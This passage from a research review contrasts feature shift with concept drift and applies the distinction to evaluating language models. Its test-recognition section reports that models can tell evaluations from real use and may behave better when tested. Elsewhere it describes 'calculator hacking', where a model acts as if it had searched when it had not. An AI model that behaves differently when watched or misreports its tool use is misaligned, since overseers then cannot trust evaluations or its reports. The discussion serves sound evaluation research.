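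Reddy and colleagues also conclude that adding inputs with information about the hidden variable reduces concept drift and increases feature shift, and their simulation showed both effects. In the phone company example, the change would become a pure feature shift if the company recorded which towns had a rival's shop. How often feature shift occurs alone therefore depends partly on how much an organisation records.

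### Images, text and physical systems

Liu and colleagues expect strong concept drift to be less common in images and text than in tabular data. Someone who labels a photograph as a cat looks at the same pixels that the model receives, so the input usually contains what determines the label. A new camera or breed changes P(X), but people will mostly give the same picture the same label. By contrast, whether someone earns $50,000 depends on their employer, the local economy and much else that isn't in the table. Zeng and colleagues make the same contrast, and add that high-quality human labels are consistent across different images.

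This is a plausible argument about how people produce labels, but neither study measured shifts in images. It also has exceptions, such as severe labelling noise, which Liu and colleagues mention, and changes in the labelling rules. Cai and colleagues' analysis of satellite images fits the argument for the ordinary network, but not for the one trained to find features that look alike over time.

Tables of physical measurements may also be an exception to the pattern in census data. A virtual flow meter is a model that uses sensor readings, such as pressure and the opening of the choke valve, to estimate how much oil, gas and water a well produces. In *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications*, Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2022) say they believe that changes in the inputs are the main cause of dataset shift in these models.

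Feature shift could occur alone in a model that predicts a well's flow from pressure and choke opening. As the reservoir empties, the pressure falls, and engineers open the choke further to keep production steady. The model's inputs then include combinations of pressure and choke opening that were rare or absent in its training data, but the same readings could still correspond to the same flow. Sand can cause concept drift, however, by wearing down the equipment, because the flow can then change even when the readings do not.

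Hotvedt and colleagues used five years of data from ten wells on the Norwegian continental shelf to study how often to update a model. They chose an interval with a test that compares average inputs between periods, which can detect only feature shift. Frequent updating kept the predictions accurate when new measurements arrived often, but this doesn't identify the cause, because updating can help after either feature shift or concept drift. They did not measure how much each contributes, and they say the two can be hard to separate.

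### What this means for choosing a model

A team usually picks the model with the best validation score, so it matters whether models that do well on the source also do well on the target. Earlier research, mostly on images, found a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy, known as "accuracy on the line". In WhyShift, the relation was strong for the constructed shift in age (R² = 0.84) but weak for the move from California to Puerto Rico (R² = 0.19), where source accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation in target accuracy.

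Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line fails under concept drift, and the two pairs dominated by feature shift do have the highest R² values. Among the other five pairs, however, R² does not fall steadily as the share of concept drift rises. The taxi data have the largest share and an R² of 0.51, while the accident data have the smallest share of the five and an R² of 0.04. The share of concept drift is therefore a poor predictor of how well source accuracy will rank models on a particular target.

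*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) partly conflicts with this conclusion. It covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and health care, and finds a linear trend between source and target accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because a trend across tasks can arise when some tasks are harder than others in both source and target. Such a trend wouldn't help a team choose between models for a single task. The paper also finds that the loss of accuracy is strongly related to changes in P(Y). As the phone company's campaign shows, P(Y) can change under pure feature shift as well as under concept drift, so this relationship doesn't show which kind occurred.

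Even a strong relation between source and target scores under feature shift has limited value. In the shift from younger to older people, the source score was a good guide to which models were better, but accuracy on the target was still 11.2 points lower. The ranking of models can also change. Suppose the phone company has a second model that is correct for 94% of annual customers and 72% of monthly ones. On the old mix it scores 89.6%, slightly below the first model's 90%. After the campaign it scores 76.4%, above the first model's 75%. Importance weights would reveal this reversal before any new outcomes arrived.

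Under concept drift, a team needs labelled data from the target to choose a model's settings well. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings for the move to Puerto Rico. They got similar results whether they used average accuracy on the source, accuracy in the worst source subgroup, or the smallest gap between subgroups. Using labelled data from Puerto Rico gave much better results for tree-based models and for models trained to withstand a range of possible shifts.

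Zeng and colleagues found that a few labels can help. They turned each census record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on these lists. Further training on 32 labelled cases from the target raised the F1 score for public insurance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the most concept drift.

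They also tested how to divide 64 target labels between choosing a model and training it. Using 32 for each worked significantly better than using all 64 for validation in the address and insurance tasks, but made little difference in the income task. They kept at least 32 target labels for validation in all these experiments.

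## How does the distinction apply to evaluations of language models?

A language model takes a text prompt as input and produces a reply. Developers evaluate it by scoring its replies to a set of test prompts, either against stored answers or with a grader (often another language model) that looks for faults such as dangerous instructions. The average of these scores is a validation score like the phone company's. It depends on which prompts occur, what counts as a good reply to each, and the model itself.

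Suppose the phone company tests a language model in January and then uses it to answer customers' questions. By June, there may be feature shift because customers are asking about prepaid contracts, which the test hardly covered. There may also be concept drift because the price of a monthly contract has risen, so an old question now has a different right answer. The supplier may also have replaced the model with a new version. That changes the predictor f but not P(X) or P(Y|X), so it is neither kind of shift, although it can change the conditional loss r(x) as concept drift does.

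| What happens | What changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users send other prompts | The inputs (feature shift) | Sample or weight test prompts to match real use |
| Right answers change | The relation (concept drift) | Date the questions and refresh the answers |
| The provider updates the model | The predictor (neither) | Rerun the old tests |

### When users' prompts differ from the test prompts

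Many safety benchmarks consist of prompts that researchers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, so they differ from ordinary use by design. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The paper concludes that a clean benchmark result provides no evidence about deployment without an assumption linking the two. It also acknowledges that the benchmarks may resemble real attackers' prompts.

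Importance weights can help if a test has the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "measure mismatch", where the benchmark gives some levels of difficulty too much weight, from a coverage gap, where it has few or no questions at some level and only new questions can fill the gap.

A developer with access to real conversations can sample test prompts from them and does not need to weight the prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an older model, cut them off after a random user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,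 such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. They used the share of replies with each fault as the forecast of its rate after release, and checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic.

Over three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused problems before, predicted it in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, which those tests never elicited from any model.

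In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and its average score was no better. Its advantage was in the categories that changed most, where it did better in 8 of 11.

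Williams and colleagues also measured how much the change in prompts mattered. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's deployment and then on conversations from its own. The model and graders were the same in both runs, so the difference in results shows the effect of a pure feature shift, described in the paper as a shift in the "prefix distribution". Without the other sources of error, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

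The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Some of these differences could also count as feature shift, because the results a tool returns are part of the model's input. Changes in what users asked caused only modest errors between successive versions of one product, but a major new feature could cause a much larger change in how people use it.

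Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so the same team tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most relevant to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. WildChat largely lacks such tasks, so reweighting its conversations could not represent them well.

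In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) call a change in users' prompts covariate shift, but they studied its effect on training, not on the accuracy of a test score. They fine-tuned three small models on WildChat conversations from one period, user group or place, and compared each with a model fine-tuned on conversations from the target setting. Across 192 settings, the models trained outside the target setting lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons, which the paper reports as "average loss". This figure doesn't measure how much quality fell, because a model that was only slightly worse on every prompt could lose every comparison.

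The losses were much smaller between periods (44% lost, 37% won) than between user groups (about 87% lost, 2% won). Yet by the paper's main measure, prompts differed slightly more between periods than between user groups, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that both models in the comparisons between periods had been trained on data from the same earlier months.

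### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test with exactly the right mix of prompts can still miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but a popular model may receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small test sets to forecast such behaviour.

A model's replies vary at random, so each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This is the conditional loss r(x) if the behaviour has a loss of 1 and anything else has a loss of 0. The method works as follows:

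1. Estimate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
3. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a. Then convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Extending the line through these points gives a forecast of about 0.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2% for one in 100,000. A company could therefore use 1,000 prompts to estimate that the worst of 100,000 would probably produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

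Jones and colleagues tested this with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Some errors were very large, and the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude.

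The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that the method requires a line that stays straight out to the scale of deployment and a test set that includes the kinds of tasks that will score highest. The second requirement is a demanding form of overlap. In the invented example, suppose that one user prompt in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the test and elicits the behaviour half the time. These prompts add only 0.005 percentage points to the average rate, but 100,000 prompts would include about ten of them, so the highest elicitation probability would be at least 50%, not 2%.

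Importance weighting can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, in which harmful replies are more common, and reweights them to match the original model. The weights correct the distribution of replies to a given prompt, but not an unrepresentative choice of prompts.

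### When a model can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, largely drove these judgements.

This matters only if the model behaves differently in the two settings. Researchers at OpenAI report that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour that developers did not intend.

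If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then whether a prompt looks like a test is a relevant input feature. Suppose a model never gives dangerous instructions in response to prompts that look like tests, but does so for 2% of similar prompts that look real. If every test prompt is recognisable, every loss in the test is zero, so any weighted average of the losses is also zero. Including a few realistic prompts would help only slightly. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts look real, compared with about 95% of prompts in deployment, each of the ten needs a weight of about 95, which reduces the effective sample size to about 11.

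Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues, but it can't supply situations that haven't occurred yet. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats a model's recognition of a test as a threat to "external validity" and says that it may be unavoidable for some tasks. Many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models are probably not yet doing, so a model given such work could reasonably suspect a test. Written tests can include this work, but a model may recognise them as tests, so adding them to replayed conversations may still not cover high-stakes work that the model takes to be real.

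### When the right answer changes

The right answer to a question about facts, prices or laws can change while the question stays the same. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with web sources in July 2025. In four of the five, 24% to 37% of these answers no longer matched. One benchmark, for example, still gave China, not India, as the world's most populous country.

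The figure for the fifth, BoolQ, was 64%. This is hard to believe because BoolQ's questions are yes/no, so random answers would disagree with the stored ones only about half the time. The other figures are also rough, since about a tenth of the retrieved answers failed a manual check.

Jiang and colleagues call the problem "temporal misalignment", but it fits the definition of concept drift. It can make a score too low, because an outdated answer key marks an up-to-date model wrong. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on up to 24% of the time-sensitive questions in a benchmark. It can also make a score too high, because a model as outdated as the key keeps its high score while its answers to users get worse.

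Adding a date to the question can turn this concept drift into feature shift, just as recording the rival's shops would for the phone company. For example, the answer to "Which country has the most people?" can change over time unless the question specifies a date, such as July 2025. The problem is then a lack of overlap, because an old test contains no questions about later dates.

The correct answer to a legal question can depend on the date. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built a set of 312 dated questions about German statutes. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a notice of termination. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a written objection on 1 January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood test without a judge's approval in March 2017. This was unlawful at the time, but would have been lawful after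 an amendment that August. Updating every answer to current law would therefore make some answers wrong.

Without outside sources, the models did badly on amendments that came after their training data. Web search helped inconsistently and tended to make them apply new law to old cases. Retrieving only the provisions in force when the facts of the case occurred worked much better.

A dated test can also overstate how well a model answers users' undated questions. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed thousands of addresses. Phan and Nguyen (2026) built *ViAdminShift*, a set of 7,995 questions about the reform, with unchanged places as controls to separate outdated answers from other errors. They also tested 67 models with related questions, and the answers of at least 20 showed knowledge of the reform. But when asked about an old address without a date, 14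 of these models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100% for some models.

The date's placement also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Test makers should therefore record the date with each answer but show it to the model only where the real product would.

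Another approach is to leave the question undated and refresh the answer. *LiveSearch* (2026) stores each financial question with a program that computes its answer, reruns the programs daily, and links each score to the date of the answers used. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) fetches answers from live websites when the model is tested. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) classifies questions by how often their answers change, and a test maker could use similar labels to decide which answers need frequent updates.

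Updating a benchmark's answers may not be enough if its questions stay the same. *OKBench* (2025) describes FreshQA as a set of about 600 fixed questions whose answers people update regularly. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro without internet access answered 74.3% of FreshQA correctly, but only 20.5% of questions about recent news. The news questions may also be harder for other reasons, but the gap suggests that a model can answer much of FreshQA from memory. FreshQA is therefore a poor test of whether a model can find new information.

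### When the provider changes the model

Many companies request a provider's model by name over the internet. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the provider can change what they receive. In "version drift", the name still refers to the same model, but the provider delivers it differently. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model.

Such changes can happen without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each model gave to single tokens (words or parts of words) and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Two providers declined the researchers' request for details. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that unannounced changes weaken the connection between published evaluations and the system people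 use.

A company can check whether a model has changed by rerunning its old test with the same prompts, answers and grader. Feature shift and concept drift can't affect the result, so any difference beyond chance must come from the model or the way the provider runs it. This works even if some of the stored answers are out of date. But the old test can't show whether the model is still good enough for current use, so *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh set from a shifted distribution.

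An average score can hide a change. Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 100 of 1,000 test prompts, but not the same ones. The refusal rate is 10% both times, although 200 prompts now have a different outcome. *RADE* therefore proposes measuring how often the outcome changes,

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. In this example D is 20%. A change isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows which prompts to inspect. D also misses changes in what an answer says, so the company still needs to score the answers for correctness.

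The company should run the test with the same settings its users get. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering hid most of the change that harmful training had caused. The method uses the same judge before and after an update, so the judge's biases cancel out, but it can't detect a change that disappears when the model recognises the test.

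## Is pure feature shift under-studied, and why?

Researchers who work on data streams have said for years that their field concentrates on concept drift and neglects pure feature shift, while researchers who work on tabular data have said that most work deals with changes in the inputs and too little deals with concept drift.

In data-stream research, *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) reported a "significant lack of research on virtual drift", although virtual drift can also reduce accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues (2021) said much the same. *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method* (Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill, 2022) called virtual drift "not well studied", and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) said that the literature often treats it superficially.

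These statements are not fully independent, because Leandro Minku is an author of both the 2017 and the 2021 papers. None of them comes with a count of papers, and "virtual drift" does not have the same meaning in all of them. Wang and colleagues include changes in the base rate, P(Y), because they hold that these can leave both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, which is true only if the inputs determine the label. Cossu and colleagues use the term for changes that give a model inputs from regions of the input space where it had little or no data.

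On the other side, Liu and colleagues, who built the WhyShift testbed, argue that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on pure feature shift. Zeng and colleagues describe a large body of work on changes in the inputs but only "relatively limited" work on changes in P(Y|X). They add that most studies of domain adaptation (adapting a model from source data to target data) deal with input shifts in images. The two papers share authors, and the later one cites the earlier one for support. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is more cautious, saying only that covariate shift "may be the most widely studied" kind of distribution shift.

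Both sides could be right, since they are describing different literatures.

### What the counts show

One large review suggests that feature shift gets plenty of attention. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) covers 449 papers on language processing that mention generalisation in the title or abstract. Generalisation here means a model's ability to cope with data unlike its training data. The review classifies the papers' 619 experiments by kind of shift, and the vast majority concern covariate shift, defined as pure feature shift. Two other categories, "label shift" and "full shift", involve concept drift. Label shift here means a change in P(Y|X) alone, not in the base rate, while full shift means a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X).

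Their method of classification favours this result. If the task stayed the same, they assumed an experiment was about covariate shift unless its authors said otherwise. They acknowledge that a change in the kind of text can also change the right labels. In one of their examples, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Studies of transfer between kinds of text make up more than 30% of the total, so this default could have affected many classifications.

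The number of studies found also depends on the search term. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same example has contradictory labels in the training and test data, it is unclear what a model that generalises well should do. Researchers therefore seldom use concept drift to test generalisation, so a search for papers on generalisation will find few studies of concept drift. A search for papers on drift could give a very different count.

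The review is good evidence that feature shift is a major topic in language processing, though many of the shifts may not be pure. It can't settle the dispute about data streams, where the evidence is researchers' judgements about their own field. For example, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) say in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that most approaches look for drift in the loss of a model that keeps learning. A recent survey, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), explains both real and virtual drift but is devoted to detectors of this kind.

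Some recent work on data streams takes feature shift seriously. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) covers detectors that use only the inputs, and warns that virtual drift may still cause problems for a model. Oda's 2026 monitor is meant to identify the kind of change. But other papers from 2026 still treat feature shift as a side issue.

### The belief that feature shift does no harm

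Oliveira and colleagues say pure feature shift is neglected because it leaves the true class boundary unchanged. Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill's reason is that virtual drift "does not affect the model's outputs".

The belief still appears in recent papers. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) says that a change in the inputs alone may not need handling, although detecting it can help people understand their data. It also says that detecting concept drift and retraining the model is very important. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) describes virtual drift as a change "not yet related to" a loss of performance.

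Pure feature shift can lower a model's accuracy. The phone company's campaign cut its model's accuracy from 90% to 75% without moving the true boundary. Pure feature shift can also change how often a model gives each output. For example, a model that gives monthly customers a 30% probability of leaving will output that probability four times as often after the campaign.

These papers document the belief that feature shift is harmless, but they don't prove that this belief caused the neglect. Both Oliveira and colleagues and Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill attribute the belief to other researchers without evidence of how those researchers chose their topics. The explanation is still plausible, because researchers have little reason to work on a problem they consider harmless.

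A weaker version of the belief is that feature shift does harm, but less than concept drift. Vaquet and Hinder (2026) call this "folklore" in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* and report that Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues tested it in *Real vs. Virtual Drift* (2026). Concept drift did more harm than feature shift in synthetic streams, but *Real vs. Virtual Drift* could not confirm this difference in real datasets, where drift raised the loss only marginally.

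Even researchers who argue that feature shift matters usually look for the harm in the model's learned boundary. Cossu and colleagues distinguish a "zoom-in" drift, in which cases move to a region where the model had few examples and learned only a rough boundary, from an "expansionary" drift, in which cases appear in a region that used to be empty. Importance weights can in principle correct the validation score after a zoom-in drift, but not after an expansionary one, which breaks overlap. Neither category describes the phone company's campaign, where the model already has the right boundary and accuracy falls because unpredictable customers become more common. A researcher who looked only for faults in the model would find none, and could miss that the validation score is wrong.

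### Detectors that watch the error rate

Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill say that the most popular drift detectors, including ADWIN and DDM, track a model's error rate, and Hinder and colleagues agree. These detectors therefore miss any feature shift that doesn't raise the error rate. They do react to harmful feature shift, but Oda points out that they label every alarm as concept drift. The shift then gets the response meant for concept drift. Researchers who rely on such detectors have little occasion to study feature shift separately.

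Some researchers think there is no need to study pure feature shift. In *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification*, Abassi (2019) says research focuses on concept drift because a few of the techniques for it may also work for certain kinds of virtual drift. Vaquet and Hinder, citing a 2023 paper by Hinder and colleagues, say the two kinds of drift can't be distinguished in practice because the models people use are too limited in complexity.

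Wang and colleagues argue that pure feature shift and concept drift need different techniques. Methods for concept drift often reset the model and retrain it, which throws away old examples that are still valid after a pure feature shift. Wang and colleagues expect calibrating the existing classifier to be more effective and efficient in that case. Dynse, one of the systems that Oliveira and colleagues tested, shows how the two needs can conflict. It chooses classifiers using a window of recent examples. A long window suits feature shift because it covers more of the input space, while a short one suits concept drift because it drops old examples sooner. The user has to set the length in advance, so a single run can suit only one kind of change.

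Experiments by Vaquet and Hinder give some indirect support to the case against resets. They reset a model after every detector alarm, including false ones. In 26 of 36 combinations of stream, model and detector, error was higher when there were more false alarms. A false alarm resembles a pure feature shift in that what the model has learned is still correct, but after a feature shift the model may also need to learn about new regions. However, full resets helped in Oliveira and colleagues' experiments even on a stream that contained only feature shift, so Abassi's explanation has some basis.

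The way researchers evaluate stream learners may also contribute to the neglect, although this is an inference. In the standard test-then-train procedure, as Cossu and colleagues describe it, the true label of each case arrives before the next case does. Researchers can therefore use the recent error rate to measure performance after any kind of change, without correcting an old validation score. The phone company needs a correction because its labels arrive three months late, a delay that the standard procedure leaves out.

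### Streams built around changing labels

Data stream researchers have few real datasets. In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza and colleagues analysed more than 150 papers from two decades and found that the field had relied on about 15 real datasets, but they counted more than 300 static classification datasets in a single public repository. Even when researchers know a stream contains drift, they often don't know what kind it is or when it happened. For example, no drift type is listed for the three real datasets in Oliveira and colleagues' experiments.

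A method can also score well on Electricity, probably the most popular of these datasets, by following recent labels, whether or not it handles drift properly. The task is to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales will rise or fall. Repeating the last label is right 85% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if the labels were independent.

Researchers also add artificial drift to static data. Souza and colleagues list four common ways of doing this:

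- swapping the labels of two classes, which changes P(Y|X) and leaves the inputs alone
- merging classes, which also changes only P(Y|X)
- moving the values of some features into other columns while keeping the labels, which usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X)
- sorting the records by a feature and then hiding that feature from the model, which can change both as well.

None of these reliably produces a pure feature shift, but researchers could easily produce one by sorting the records by a feature the model can see. Hinder and colleagues (2022) did something similar by using a random decision tree to divide the input space into segments. They had first shuffled the real datasets to remove any unknown drift and switched labels to create concept drift.

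Fully synthetic streams can make concept drift look especially harmful. In the Sine stream that Vaquet and Hinder used, the drift flips the labels. If every label were reversed in the phone company's data, its model's accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%. A change in the mix of contracts alone could lower it only to 70%, because the model is right about 95% of annual customers and 70% of monthly ones. Comparing a label reversal with a moderate feature shift therefore reflects the choice of stream more than the difference between the two kinds of change.

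This choice can influence later work. Vaquet and Hinder generated 2,000 synthetic streams, all with abrupt concept drift, because that kind had raised the loss most in the earlier study by Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues. They explain that detectors would have missed smaller increases in loss, leaving little to analyse. That was sensible for a study of detectors, but it shows how the focus on concept drift can sustain itself. Benchmarks with severe concept drift can make it look like the more harmful kind, which leads researchers to pick it for their next experiment.

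Testing a detector requires knowing when the drift happened, which is hard without synthetic data. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, such tests therefore rely almost entirely on synthetic streams. Oliveira and colleagues generated their concept-drift streams with an existing software tool, but took their two feature-shift streams from their own earlier paper. The lack of ready-made feature-shift streams probably discourages some researchers, although Vaquet and Hinder's explanation is the only direct evidence here of how anyone chose their data.

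### The shortage of natural examples

Pure feature shift is hard to demonstrate in natural data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* explains that the true shifts in a dataset can't be measured without knowing the true distributions. It offers approximate measures but warns that they can't directly show whether a given kind of shift caused a change in performance. A finite sample can reveal a large change in P(Y|X), but it can't prove that P(Y|X) stayed exactly the same, as pure feature shift requires.

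The difficulty is greater when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is not well defined in that case, and proposes a replacement. The phone company has the same problem with its prepaid customers.

Better records of when a change happened don't remove the difficulty, because the inputs and the relation often change together. Souza and colleagues used an optical sensor to record flying insects and built 11 datasets in which they knew when and how the data changed. When Oda applied the two-part monitor to insect streams with documented change points, it split each concept drift into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the relation.

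The shortage of natural examples of pure feature shift is well documented, but it can't explain why stream researchers prefer concept drift, because natural data in which only P(Y|X) changes is presumably rare too. The shortage better explains why people who study either kind of change resort to artificial data.

### Work under other names

People who search for "virtual drift" may miss some research on feature shift. Souza and colleagues note that changes in the data distribution go by many names, and Abassi even gives "covariant shift" as another name for concept drift. Brenning and Suesse published their work on validating pollution maps as research on spatial prediction, and Kouw and colleagues presented their control variate as a remedy for sample selection bias.

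Continual learning is another example. Researchers train a model on one task after another and try to stop it from forgetting the earlier ones. Cossu and colleagues explain that these methods are meant for settings in which each new task extends the problem without contradicting what came before. They define this as virtual drift, and it is usually the expansionary kind. The field therefore studies a form of feature shift, but it is mainly concerned with forgetting, not with whether an old validation score still holds.

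The names clearly differ, but the idea that they have kept researchers apart is a guess. Souza and colleagues, who work on data streams, discuss at length how Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift, so the separation is not complete. One could test the idea by counting how often papers on data streams cite the literature on importance weighting.

### Where the claim holds

Pure feature shift is probably under-studied in research on data streams. Several groups of researchers say so, the most popular detectors don't distinguish it from concept drift, and the usual ways of simulating drift seldom produce feature shift alone. A count of stream papers by the kind of drift they study would make the case much stronger.

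Pure feature shift is not under-studied in theory or adaptation. Shimodaira published his results on weighting in 2000, and researchers have since worked out when weights are needed, how to estimate them and how to limit their variance. New theory continues to appear. For example, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* derives a bound on a model's error that covers both feature shift and concept drift, with estimators for each.

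The claim is also largely right about validation on natural data. A full test of a corrected validation score needs real inputs that have shifted naturally, good evidence that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, and target labels to check the score against. The studies in earlier sections seldom have all three. Brenning and Suesse used real monitoring stations, but nobody knows the true error of their pollution map. Amoukou and colleagues had all the labels, but created their pure feature shifts by removing records. In WhyShift, 13% of the loss was still due to concept drift in the natural pair that came closest to pure feature shift.

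The language-processing papers don't fill this gap. Hupkes and colleagues found that almost half of the studies they reviewed use naturally occurring shifts, but they often applied the label "covariate shift" as a default assumption. They acknowledge that it is usually impossible to estimate how two natural distributions differ.

OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations from two real deployments comes closer, because only the inputs could differ. But it was designed to measure how much the new prompts mattered, not whether weights could have corrected for them. Other teams could run such a test if they can get labels on demand, for instance by having the same experts label old and new photographs under the same instructions. The phone company can't do this, because its labels record what customers did at different times.

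The shortage of tests on naturally occurring shifts matters more for feature shift than for concept drift. Recent labels can measure a model's current performance after either change, but reweighting depends on P(Y|X) staying the same, as it does under pure feature shift. Most of the evidence that reweighting works comes from data in which the experimenters kept P(Y|X) fixed by design.
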